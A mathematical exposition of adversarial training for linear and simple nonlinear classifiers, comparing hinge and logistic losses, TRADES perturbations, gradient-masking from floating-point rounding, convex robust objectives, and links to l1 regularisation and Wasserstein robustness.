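Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, chooses perturbations without using the true label. Its objective is ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed input plus a penalty for the largest change in the prediction anywhere in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021) writes the penalty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)), which measures how much the predicted probabilities differ before and after the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues write it as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, which differs from the divergence only by a term that does not depend on δ. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) contrasts TRADES with standard adversarial training, which looks for the input with the highest loss on the true label.

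For a two-class linear classifier, let s be the original score, σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) the predicted probability of class +1, and s + t the score after the perturbation, with t between −r and r. The divergence is

D(t) = log(1 + exp(s + t)) − σ(s)·(s + t) + a constant,

and its slope in t is σ(s + t) − σ(s). The slope is negative for t < 0 and positive for t > 0, so D is lowest at t = 0 and largest at one of the two ends.

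To find out which end, suppose s is positive and compare equal steps in both directions. The difference D(t) − D(−t) starts at zero and has slope

σ(s + t) + σ(s − t) − 2σ(s).

The first two terms add up to 1 + sinh(s)/(cosh(s) + cosh(t)), which falls as t grows from zero, so the slope is negative. Therefore D(r) < D(−r), and the adversary lowers the score. For negative s, the mirror image of this argument shows that the adversary raises it. The worst-case perturbation is

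δ = −ε·sign(s)·sign(w),

which moves the score towards zero, and past it if r is larger than |s|. Intuitively, the probability changes fastest when the score is near zero, so a step in that direction changes the prediction more. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence leads to the same direction.

For a correctly classified example, sign(s) = y and the perturbation is the usual −ε·y·sign(w). For a misclassified one, sign(s) = −y, so the perturbation raises the margin. If an example of class +1 has a score of −1 and r = 1.5, moving the score up to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.257, while moving it down to −2.5 gives 0.169. The TRADES adversary therefore moves the score to 0.5, which makes the classification correct, whereas the cross-entropy and hinge adversaries would both move it to −2.5.

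The preference for one side is weak when the ball is small. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) expands the divergence in δ and finds no first-order term. The second-order term is the same for δ and −δ, so only higher-order terms distinguish the two. In the example above, with r = 0.1, the divergence is 0.000998 towards zero and 0.000968 away from it.

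The missing first-order term also affects the search that TRADES uses in practice. The gradient is zero at the unperturbed input, so Zhang and colleagues start from a tiny random perturbation and take repeated steps along the sign of the gradient. In a linear two-class model, those steps keep pushing the score in whichever direction the random start moved it, so the search ends on the wrong side about half the time. More steps would not correct this, because both ends are local maxima.

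*The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend (2022)* criticises the penalty for misguiding training when the classifier gets the unperturbed example wrong. In the linear case, the perturbed input may be on the correct side of the boundary, yet the penalty is smallest when both inputs receive the same wrong prediction. The ordinary cross-entropy term favours the correct label, so the net effect depends on the weight of the penalty.

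Zhang and colleagues split robust error into ordinary errors and correctly classified examples that lie within reach of the boundary, and they designed their penalty to limit the latter. They could leave out the label because a misclassified example already counts as an ordinary error, so the direction of its perturbation does not matter for their bound. A penalty without labels can also use unlabelled data. The wrong direction on misclassified examples evidently did not prevent a large improvement on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Their TRADES network reached 56.61% accuracy there under a 20-step attack, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

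### Nonlinear models

In a neural network, the gradient of the score plays the role of w, but it changes from point to point, so a step based on its signs is only a first-order approximation of the worst case. For instance, if the score is x² − 0.05 for a single feature x, an example at x = 0.3 with label +1 has a margin of 0.04. The gradient there is positive, so the sign step with ε = 1 moves x down to −0.7, where the margin increases to 0.44. A smaller step to x = 0 would have made the margin −0.05 and caused an error.

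Many networks are piecewise linear, and the linear result holds within each piece. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive (the unit is active) and zero otherwise. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) fixes which units are active and shows that the worst-case perturbation for hinge loss is again −ε times a sign vector, here the signs of y times the combined weights of the active units. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) uses a related idea for large networks with random first-layer weights. Units far enough from their switching point stay on the same linear piece, and the rest contribute negligibly in the limit.

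Monotonicity still helps when the perturbation can switch a network's units on and off. A two-class network with one output f(x) has margin y·f(x), and any loss that never rises with the margin is largest where the margin is smallest. Cross-entropy and hinge loss therefore share a worst-case perturbation, although there is usually no formula for it. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses monotonicity to get a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss by evaluating the loss at bounds on the network's outputs.

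Practical attacks on networks follow gradients to search for the perturbation, and different losses can lead to different perturbations. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared several losses for this search on CIFAR-10 and found that the choice affected robust accuracy. Using a margin loss during training caused noticeable gradient masking, in which gradients become less useful for finding perturbations that fool the network. The networks also had ten outputs, so their cross-entropy was not a function of a single margin.

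## Flat regions, uniqueness and one-step attacks

The sign vector maximises both losses. The logistic loss is strictly decreasing in the margin m, while the hinge loss is flat above m = 1. This flat part affects whether other perturbations do equally well and whether an attack that follows the gradient finds any of them.

### When the maximiser is unique

To maximise the logistic loss, a perturbation has to lower the margin to m − r. Only the sign vector does this, so the worst-case perturbation is unique except on features with zero weight, which can change by any amount up to ε.

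For the hinge loss, whether the maximiser is unique depends on the robust margin m − r. If m − r is below 1, the largest loss in the ball is 1 − m + r, which is positive. Only a perturbation that lowers the margin to m − r attains it, so the maximiser is unique in the same sense. If m − r is 1 or more, the loss is zero everywhere in the ball, so every δ is a maximiser, including δ = 0. In the three-feature example, with w = (2, −1, 0.5), m = 3 and ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, the maximiser becomes unique once ε exceeds (3 − 1)/3.5, or about 0.571.

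The free coordinates can affect training even though they don't affect the loss. At the perturbed input, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to w_j is −y·σ(r − m)·(x_j + δ_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If w_j = 0, different choices of δ_j give different updates to that weight. Feng and Paudice use the convention that the subgradient of |w_j| is zero at w_j = 0, as in PyTorch, which leaves feature j unperturbed. For a hinge loss with a robust margin above 1, the choice of δ doesn't affect the update, because the gradient with respect to the weights is zero throughout the ball.

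### One step along the gradient

The one-step sign attack sets δ = ε·sign(∇ₓℓ), where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For the logistic loss,

∇ₓℓ = −y·σ(−m)·w.

The factor σ(−m) is positive at every margin, so taking the sign of the gradient removes it and leaves −y·sign(w). One step therefore gives the exact worst case, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted for logistic regression.

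The hinge loss has gradient −y·w when m is below 1 and zero when m is above 1. The attack is exact for an active example, but for any other example it returns δ = 0, because the sign of zero is zero. (At m = 1 the result depends on the subgradient that the software picks.)

In the three-feature example, the logistic gradient is (−0.095, 0.047, −0.024). With ε = 0.7, the step lowers the margin from 3 to 0.55 and raises the logistic loss from 0.049 to 0.455. The hinge loss at the perturbed point is 0.45, but a gradient-based attack on the hinge loss does not reach that point because the hinge gradient at x is zero.

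| ε | Robust margin | Logistic loss, worst case | Logistic loss, one step | Hinge loss, worst case | Hinge loss, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.5 | 0 |

At ε = 0.5, the whole ball has zero hinge loss, so the attack misses no perturbation that would increase the loss. At ε = 1, some perturbation in the ball would cause an error, but the attack leaves the example correctly classified. An evaluation based on this attack counts every example with a margin above 1 as robust, however large ε is.

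The same failure would distort training on one-step hinge attacks. With r = 2.45, an example with a margin of 0.99 has a loss of 2.46 after the attack, and one with a margin of 1.01 has a loss of 0. The true worst-case losses are 2.46 and 2.44. Training would therefore favor weights that put each margin just past 1, where the attack stops working.

Taking more steps doesn't help if the attack starts at x. Projected gradient descent, the standard multi-step attack, repeats the sign step and moves the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. It often starts at a random point in the ball, where the hinge loss may be positive. At ε = 0.7 in the example, the loss is positive only in a corner with 0.55% of the box's volume, so only about one random start in 180 would succeed. With many features the chance is usually much smaller, because random changes mostly cancel in the score.

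### Attacking the margin

An attack can avoid the flat regions by maximising −m instead of the training loss. The gradient of −m with respect to the input is −y·w everywhere, so one step finds a perturbation that maximises both the logistic and the hinge loss, whatever the margin. The classifier can still be trained on the hinge loss, since only the search for δ changes.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, use "hinge loss" differently, for the highest wrong-class score minus the true class's score. With two classes this difference is −m, with no cut-off at zero. This loss therefore has no flat region, and attacking it is the same as attacking the margin.

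### Rounding in the cross-entropy gradient

The logistic gradient is never zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it zero on a computer. Deep-learning software commonly uses 32-bit single precision, in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A probability much closer to 1 than that rounds to exactly 1.

For a linear classifier with two outputs, let p_y and p_k be the softmax probabilities of the true class and the wrong class, and w_y and w_k their weight vectors. The gradient of the cross-entropy in the input is

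(p_y − 1)·w_y + p_k·w_k.

In exact arithmetic p_k = 1 − p_y, so the gradient is p_k·(w_k − w_y), which points along −y·w. In single precision, the coefficient of w_y, p_y − 1, becomes zero once the margin m passes about 17. The coefficient of w_k, p_k, stays nonzero at much larger margins because floating-point formats can store very small numbers accurately. It becomes zero only when exp(−m) is too small for the format, which Yu and Xu find happens at a margin of about 16.64 in half precision (16 bits), 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision (64 bits).

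Scaling up the weights and biases enlarges every margin without changing any prediction, so it can push the gradient past these limits. Here is the three-feature example at three scales:

| Weights multiplied by | Margin | Exact p_k | p_y − 1, single precision | p_k, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.047 | −0.047 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 30 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 300 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 0 | 0 |

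An adversary with ε = 1 can cause an error at every weight scale. But multiplying the weights by 100 makes the computed gradient zero, so the one-step attack does nothing, just like the attack on the hinge loss.

With the weights multiplied by 10, the attack can go in the wrong direction. The computed gradient contains only the term p_k·w_k, so its signs are those of the wrong class's weights. Suppose w_y = (25, −4, 6) and w_k = (5, 6, 1), so that w_y − w_k = (20, −10, 5). The computed gradient is positive in every coordinate, and a step with ε = 1 raises the margin from 30 to 45. The correct step would have lowered it to −5.

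Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, describe this fault in standard implementations. When the true class's score is much larger than the others, its gradient rounds to zero and the gradients over the scores no longer sum to zero. They focus on training, where the same coefficients multiply the weight updates. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) had named the effect "Softmax Collapse". In its experiments, small networks learning modular addition without regularisation began to generalise, then stopped improving when the gradients from a large fraction of the training samples became zero.

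The wrong-direction error cannot occur in a logistic regression with one output, because a single factor multiplies the whole of w. That factor can still round to zero, which happens in single precision at a margin of about 17 if the code computes it as σ(m) − 1. Evaluating σ(−m) directly can keep it nonzero at margins several times larger. Smaller rounding errors in the factor don't affect the sign attack, which ignores the factor's size.

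### Overestimated robustness in deep networks

The clearest measurements of this fault come from deep networks, whose last layer is usually a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, and projected gradient descent was ineffective. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by 10, 100 and 1,000, the rescaling alone made the attack much stronger, so the network's apparent robustness came largely from the size of its scores.

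They also proposed a loss for attacks that does not depend on scale, the difference-of-logits ratio. (Logits are the scores before the softmax.) It is

−(z_y − z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the true class's score, z_k the highest wrong score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the largest and third-largest scores. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, which classified 81.30% of unmodified images correctly, a cross-entropy attack left an accuracy of 79.67%. The ratio loss reduced it to 44.50%, and to 41.16% when the attack aimed at each wrong class in turn.

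This network was an extreme case. Croce and Hein compared losses for l-infinity attacks on 43 networks. Average accuracy was 54.00% under the cross-entropy attack, 49.46% under an attack on the plain score difference and 48.53% under an attack on the ratio loss. These averages also reflect other weaknesses of cross-entropy as an attack loss, so rounding explains only part of the difference.

Yu and Xu measured score gaps in the thousands, beyond the limit even for double precision, in the network by Atzmon and colleagues, and gaps below 10 in a TRADES network. They rescale the scores before the softmax so that the gap between the two highest is about 1. Rescaling lowered accuracy under a one-step attack from 79.83% to 49.76%, and under a 100-step attack from 79.79% to 40.06%. The caption attributes these figures to TRADES, but they match the results for the network by Atzmon and colleagues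 elsewhere in the paper. For a linear classifier with two classes, the first rescaled step would have found the exact worst-case perturbation.

Yu and Xu also attribute the weakness of cross-entropy attacks on networks with small score gaps to ordinary rounding. But in their own test, a TRADES network's accuracy under the standard attack hardly changed between half, single and double precision, which counts against this explanation. Rescaling could instead have improved the attack because, with ten classes, it also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. A linear model with two classes has only one wrong class, so there rescaling can help only by undoing rounding.

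Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replace the fixed gap of 1 with one they recompute at every step to minimise a bound on the relative error. For a correctly classified example with two classes, their criterion reduces to maximising t/(1 + exp(t)) over the rescaled gap t, which gives t ≈ 1.28. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was almost the same under the new loss (40.12%) as under the plain score difference (40.07%), compared with 79.12% under cross-entropy.

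### Ballot images with two classes

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained binary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, using greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. The cross-entropy gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 test images for ResNet-20, a convolutional network trained without any defence, but on none of them for a linear support vector machine.

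One image with a zero gradient had scores of 49.2 and −48.6. The gap of 97.8 is slightly below Yu and Xu's limit for single precision, but the wrong class's probability, about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, is so small that the format can represent it only with reduced accuracy. Some hardware replaces such numbers with zero, which probably explains why the gradient was zero below the limit. A similar image with a gap of 36.6 had a nonzero gradient, but that gap is well above 17, so the gradient may still point in the wrong direction.

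The ratio loss needs a third score, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, which makes it an attack on the margin. They compared it with cross-entropy at radii up to ε = 1, where the adversary can replace an image with any other image. At that radius, ResNet-20 appeared 100% accurate under the cross-entropy attack but was 0% accurate under the margin attack. VGG-16, another convolutional network, was trained on a larger set that included ambiguous marks. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 0% at ε = 64/255 to 45.3% at ε = 1. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so an increase like this is a sign that the attack failed.

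For the support vector machine (SVM), the cross-entropy and margin attacks gave the same accuracy at all six radii, as the theory predicts for a linear classifier with two classes. The SVM's average outputs for filled bubbles were 0.994 and 0.006, far too close together for rounding to matter. Mahmood and colleagues trained it with a regularisation parameter of 10⁻⁸, which penalises large weights very heavily in scikit-learn, the library they used.

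## The two robust objectives compared

The adversary lowers every margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, so the inner maximum drops out of the training problem and leaves a formula in w and b alone. With m_i = y_i(w·x_i + b) for the margin of example i, the robust objective for logistic loss is

(1/n) · Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i + ε‖w‖₁)),

and for hinge loss it is

(1/n) · Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i + ε‖w‖₁).

Both formulas resemble l1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the average loss to discourage large weights. But here the norm is inside the loss, so the slope of the loss determines how strongly the norm is penalised.

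### Convexity

Both objectives are convex in w and b together. The margin m_i is linear in w and b, and every norm is convex, so z = −m_i + ε‖w‖₁ is convex. The losses apply the function g(z) = log(1 + exp(z)) or g(z) = max(0, 1 + z), and both functions are convex and never fall as z rises. Take two settings θ and θ′ of the weights and bias, and a number t between 0 and 1. Then

g(z(tθ + (1 − t)θ′)) ≤ g(t·z(θ) + (1 − t)·z(θ′)) ≤ t·g(z(θ)) + (1 − t)·g(z(θ′)).

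The left inequality holds because z is convex and g is nondecreasing, and the right inequality holds because g is convex. Averaging over the examples preserves convexity.

Another proof of convexity doesn't need the formula for the worst case. For any fixed perturbation, the loss is convex in w and b, so the worst-case loss is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore convex. This argument also covers squared loss, label smoothing and inputs with a limited range.

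Neither objective is smooth, because ‖w‖₁ has a corner wherever a weight is zero. The hinge objective also has corners wherever a robust margin equals 1.

### Solving the two problems

The hinge objective consists of straight pieces, so a linear programme can minimise it. The programme needs a variable t_i for the loss of each example and a variable u_j for the absolute value of each weight:

minimise (1/n)·(t₁ + … + t_n), subject to

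- t_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + ε(u₁ + … + u_d) and t_i ≥ 0 for every example i
- −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j for every feature j.

The constraints allow u_j to exceed |w_j|, but increasing u_j never reduces the losses, so some optimal solution has u_j = |w_j|. With 784 pixels and 10,000 images, the linear programme has 11,569 variables and 21,568 constraints. If the pixels have a limited range, the margin drop differs between examples, but it is still piecewise linear and convex in w, so a larger linear programme can handle that case.

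The logistic objective is curved, so it needs a different kind of solver. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) uses a general-purpose solver for exponential cones, a class of convex constraints built from the exponential function. The logistic loss can be written with these constraints because log(1 + exp(z)) ≤ t is equivalent to exp(z − t) + exp(−t) ≤ 1.

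General-purpose solvers can be slow on large problems. In their work on optimisation algorithms, Ribeiro and colleagues tried one on the regression version of adversarial training, using the genomes of 504 lines of wheat. That solver had not converged after a day, while their own took less than five minutes.

For classification, the obvious alternative is to train on sign attacks. Each step computes the worst-case perturbation for the current weights, then takes a gradient step on the perturbed examples. For a linear classifier, this amounts to gradient descent on the robust objective. The corners in ‖w‖₁ slow it down, and the upper bound on the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks only like 1/√k after k steps. A multi-step attack doesn't help, because one step already finds the exact worst case.

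Ribeiro and colleagues move the corners out of the objective with one extra variable s:

minimise (1/n) · Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i + s)), subject to s ≥ ε‖w‖₁.

The loss rises with s, so the best s equals ε‖w‖₁ and the problem is unchanged. The objective is now smooth in w and s. The algorithm takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. It does this by shrinking every weight toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, and raising s. Finding the right amount takes little more computation than sorting the weights.

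The guarantee improves to 1/k, or to 1/k² if the algorithm adds momentum from earlier steps. For large training sets, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend SAGA, which uses one example per step and keeps a running estimate of the full gradient. In their experiments with ε = 0.01, training on sign attacks also converged more slowly. Their reformulation requires a smooth loss, so it covers logistic loss and squared hinge loss but not ordinary hinge loss.

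### From logistic loss to hinge loss

A family of smooth losses connects the two objectives. For a positive number T, often called the temperature, consider

T·log(1 + exp((1 − m)/T)).

At T = 1 this is log(1 + exp(1 − m)), the value that ordinary logistic loss takes after a margin drop of 1. As T approaches zero, the family approaches the hinge loss. Writing z = 1 − m, the gap is

T·log(1 + exp(z/T)) − max(0, z) = T·log(1 + exp(−|z|/T)).

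The right-hand side is always positive and is largest at z = 0, where it equals T·log 2. The smooth loss is therefore above the hinge loss by at most T·log 2 at every margin, including after the adversary has lowered m to m − r. So the two robust objectives differ by at most T·log 2 for every choice of weights.

The earlier three-feature example has a margin of 3 and, at ε = 0.7, a robust margin of 0.55:

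| Loss | Before the attack | After the attack | Largest possible gap, T·log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.127 | 0.943 | 0.693 |
| T = 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.488 | 0.173 |
| T = 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.451 | 0.069 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.450 | – |

The bound also applies to training. Weights that minimise the smooth robust objective have a robust hinge objective within T·log 2 of the lowest possible value. Reducing T can therefore bring a smooth solver as close to the hinge optimum as desired, but it also makes the problem harder because the loss bends more sharply near m = 1. Attacks that follow the gradient get harder too. At T = 0.1 and m = 3, the slope is only about −2 × 10⁻⁹, so the loss there is almost as flat as the hinge loss.

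### The norm inside and outside the loss

l1 regularisation with coefficient ε minimises

(1/n) · Σ_i ℓ(m_i) + ε‖w‖₁,

where ℓ is either loss. The robust objective is never larger than this. Both losses have slopes between −1 and 0, so lowering a margin by r = ε‖w‖₁ raises the loss by at most r. The value of the l1-penalised objective is therefore an upper bound on the average worst-case loss of the same classifier.

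To find out how far the two are apart, hold the weights fixed and differentiate in ε. The penalised objective grows at the rate ‖w‖₁. The robust objective grows at the rate ‖w‖₁ multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1:

- for logistic loss, the mean of σ(−(m_i − r)), which is the average probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class on the perturbed inputs.
- for hinge loss, the fraction of examples with a robust margin below 1. (If a robust margin is exactly 1, the objective has a corner in ε.)

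For three examples with margins 3, 0.5 and −1, the table gives the increase in each one's loss and its contribution to the weight on ‖w‖₁ when r = 1.

| Margin | Robust margin | Outside penalty | Hinge increase | Logistic increase | Hinge weight | Logistic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.62 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.88 |
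| Total increase | | 3 | 2 | 1.39 | | |

The mean weight for hinge loss is 2/3 until r reaches 2. Beyond that, the example with margin 3 is also active and the mean weight is 1. For logistic loss, the mean weight is 0.39 at r = 0 and 0.54 at r = 1, and it approaches 1 as r grows.

The logistic objective sometimes increases more than the hinge objective. If all three margins were 3, the same adversary would leave the total hinge loss at zero and raise the total logistic loss by 0.24. The norm has more weight in the hinge objective when many examples are misclassified or close to the boundary, and more weight in the logistic objective when nearly all robust margins are above 1.

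The robust hinge objective equals the l1-penalised one exactly when every clean margin is at most 1. Every example then stays on the sloping part of the loss, so each loss rises by the full r. If an example has a margin above 1, some or all of its margin drop falls on the flat part, and its loss rises by less than r. For logistic loss, the two objectives are equal only when w = 0 or ε = 0, because the slope is always strictly above −1 and a margin drop of r therefore raises the loss by less than r.

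As r grows, the amount by which the loss increase falls short of r rises toward an upper limit of max(0, m − 1) for hinge loss and log(1 + exp(m)) for logistic loss. Over the three examples, these limits add up to 2 for hinge loss and 4.34 for logistic loss. A misclassified example contributes little to either total, while an example correctly classified with a large margin contributes about as much as its margin.

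The gradient in w gives another view of the difference. For the robust logistic objective it is

(1/n) · Σ_i σ(r − m_i)·(−y_i x_i + ε·sign(w)).

In the robust cross-entropy gradient, the factor σ(r − m_i) multiplies both the example's term and the norm's term, which pushes the weights towards zero. Both terms therefore shrink when the example has a large robust margin. With the norm outside the loss, the examples' terms still shrink but ε·sign(w) does not, so the penalty eventually stops the weights from growing. The robust hinge gradient has the same form as the robust cross-entropy gradient, except that the factor is 1 when the robust margin is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1.

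If a classifier robustly separates the data, multiplying w and b by a large number makes every robust margin large. As that number grows, the robust hinge objective reaches zero and the robust logistic objective approaches zero, while the penalised objective grows without limit.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted this difference in 2014. They described l1 weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training because its penalty remains even when the classifier has a good margin. They also warned that the penalty inside the loss may not fade if a model is too simple to fit its data. Many margins then stay low, and adversarial training worsens the underfitting.

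"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares adversarial training with an l1 penalty on maxout networks for handwritten digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. An l1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that ε, was already too large and left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but didn't improve its accuracy on new data. The result is mainly of historical interest here because these networks had several layers and ten classes. A penalty on the first layer of such a network can overestimate the damage from a worst-case perturbation by far more than it does in a linear classifier with two classes, so the factor of 100 doesn't apply to the linear case.

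### One budget for all examples

The l1-penalised objective does describe a worst case, but for a stronger adversary. Suppose the limit applies to the average perturbation instead of each one separately:

(1/n) · Σ_i ‖δ_i‖∞ ≤ ε.

The adversary can now leave most examples unchanged and use the whole budget nε on a few. It can still change every example by ε, so it can raise the loss at least as much as an adversary with a separate budget for each example.

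Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for hinge loss the shared budget gives exactly the norm-regularised objective, provided that no linear classifier separates the training data. A perturbation δ_i raises the loss of example i by at most ‖w‖₁·‖δ_i‖∞, so the average loss rises by at most ε‖w‖₁. The adversary can reach this bound because, when the data are not separable, every linear classifier has an example whose margin is zero or negative. Reducing that margin further raises the hinge loss by the same amount, so using the whole budget nε on that example raises its loss by nε‖w‖₁ and the average by ε‖w‖₁.

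For a given classifier, one example with a margin of at most 1 is enough. The theorem needs non-separable data because it covers all classifiers, and one that separates the data can be scaled up until every margin exceeds 1. The proof also works for other norms. A shared l2 budget gives a penalty on ‖w‖₂, whereas the ordinary support vector machine penalises ‖w‖₂², but the two penalties produce the same classifiers when their coefficients are suitably matched.

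Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative, whereas here the shared budget is the more pessimistic one. The conclusions differ because the budgets are matched differently. The comparison here keeps the average budget per example at ε. Xu and colleagues start from a total budget c and compare it with the smallest separate budgets that allow every way of dividing c among the examples. Since one example could receive all of c, each needs a budget of c, and the total becomes nc.

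The exact equivalence also suggests a way to choose the regularisation coefficient. The penalty is proportional to the total budget, so if that budget is uncertain, averaging the objective over its possible values replaces the budget with its mean. Xu and colleagues propose this as an alternative to cross-validation, the usual method of trying several coefficients on held-out data. This fails for separate budgets. An example with margin 3 has a hinge loss of 0 at r = 1 and 1 at r = 3, which averages 0.5, but its loss at the mean, r = 2, is 0.

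### Why logistic loss falls short

With logistic loss, the worst-case objective under a shared budget never exactly equals the penalised objective. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that for any loss with a bounded slope, the penalised objective is an upper bound on the worst-case objective, and that the two are equal if some example is already at the steepest slope. They note that logistic loss fails this condition because it reaches its steepest slope only at infinity.

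The size of the shortfall follows from how the adversary best allocates the budget. Each example's loss is convex in the amount allocated to it, so the adversary maximizes the total loss by allocating the whole budget to the example with the lowest margin, where the loss is steepest. With margins 3, 0.5 and −1 and an average margin drop of 1, the adversary lowers the margin of −1 to −4. The hinge loss of that example rises from 2 to 5, which matches the penalty of 3, but its logistic loss rises by only 2.70, from 1.31 to 4.02.

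For logistic loss, the worst-case total loss under a shared budget falls short of the l1-regularised total by less than log(1 + exp(m)), where m is the lowest margin. On non-separable data m is at most zero, so the shortfall in the average is below log(2)/n. With 10,000 examples that is less than 0.00007, so in practice the l1-regularised logistic objective almost exactly equals the worst-case average loss.

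Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also write that no efficient method is known for computing the shared-budget worst case when their condition fails. For a linear classifier with unrestricted inputs, the argument above provides one, which consists of applying the whole budget to each example in turn and taking the largest total. Each of these n totals is convex in w and b, so their maximum is also convex and training remains tractable.

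However, the penalty's threat model is strange for images. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 images, the adversary would have to change every pixel of one image by 100, even though pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

### Wasserstein robustness

Logistic loss reaches the full penalty if the adversary may also split an example into fractions. We can treat the training set as a probability distribution with mass 1/n on each example. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest possible total of mass times distance moved when turning one into the other. A Wasserstein adversary may replace the training distribution with any distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of it. For now, we assume that the distance moved is measured in the l-infinity norm and that the adversary cannot change labels.

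Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, showed that the worst-case average logistic loss under this adversary is exactly

(1/n) · Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + ε‖w‖₁.

The radius of the Wasserstein ball becomes the regularisation coefficient. Their 2017 paper extends the result to other losses, including the hinge loss, and describes a sequence of distributions that approaches the worst case. Each distribution is formed by moving a fraction γ of one example, with mass γ/n, by a distance nε/γ. Mass times distance, which the Wasserstein ball limits, is ε for every γ. A smaller fraction moves farther, so a larger share of its path lies on the steep part of the loss.

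In the three-example case, moving all of the example with margin −1 raises the total logistic loss by 2.70. Moving a tenth of it ten times as far raises the total by 2.97, and moving a hundredth of it a hundred times as far, by 2.997. The increase approaches 3 as γ approaches zero but never reaches it. In the limit, the starting margin doesn't affect the increase, so the result holds for both losses on separable data too.

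| Adversary's options, with ε‖w‖₁ = 1 | Increase in total hinge loss | Increase in total logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower each of the three margins by up to 1 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Divide a total margin drop of 3 among the examples | 3 | 2.70 |
| Also split examples into fractions | 3 | 3, as a limit |

The adversary with a separate budget for each example also fits this framework. Selvi and colleagues explain that it corresponds to the type-∞ Wasserstein distance. Bounding that distance limits how far any mass can travel, which puts the norm inside the loss. Bounding the type-1 distance defined above limits only the average distance travelled, and the norm is then outside the loss.

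Selvi and colleagues combine the two. With fixed labels and l-infinity distances throughout, their objective becomes

(1/n) · Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i + ε‖w‖₁)) + η‖w‖₁.

The inner term protects against an attacker who changes each input by up to ε. The outer term, with its own radius η, accounts for the difference between a finite training set and the population it came from. The formula holds because the derivative of the robust logistic loss with respect to the margin, like that of the ordinary logistic loss, lies between −1 and 0. The same argument gives a combined hinge objective.

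Selvi and colleagues argue that a larger ε would not replace the outer term, because a type-∞ ball has to be very large to give useful guarantees about the population and doesn't account for errors in the labels. On ten standard data sets under l2 attacks, adding distributional robustness also lowered test error compared with adversarial training alone.

The 2015 paper does allow for wrong labels, by letting the adversary flip a label, which adds κ per unit of mass to the transport distance. Flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its logistic loss by exactly m, since log(1 + exp(m)) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + m. The worst-case loss then contains an extra term, the average of max(0, m_i − λκ), where λ is a multiplier no smaller than ‖w‖₁. This term penalises confident predictions, because a wrong label raises their loss the most. It disappears as κ grows, so ordinary l1 regularisation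 corresponds to complete trust in the labels, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider untenable in most applications.

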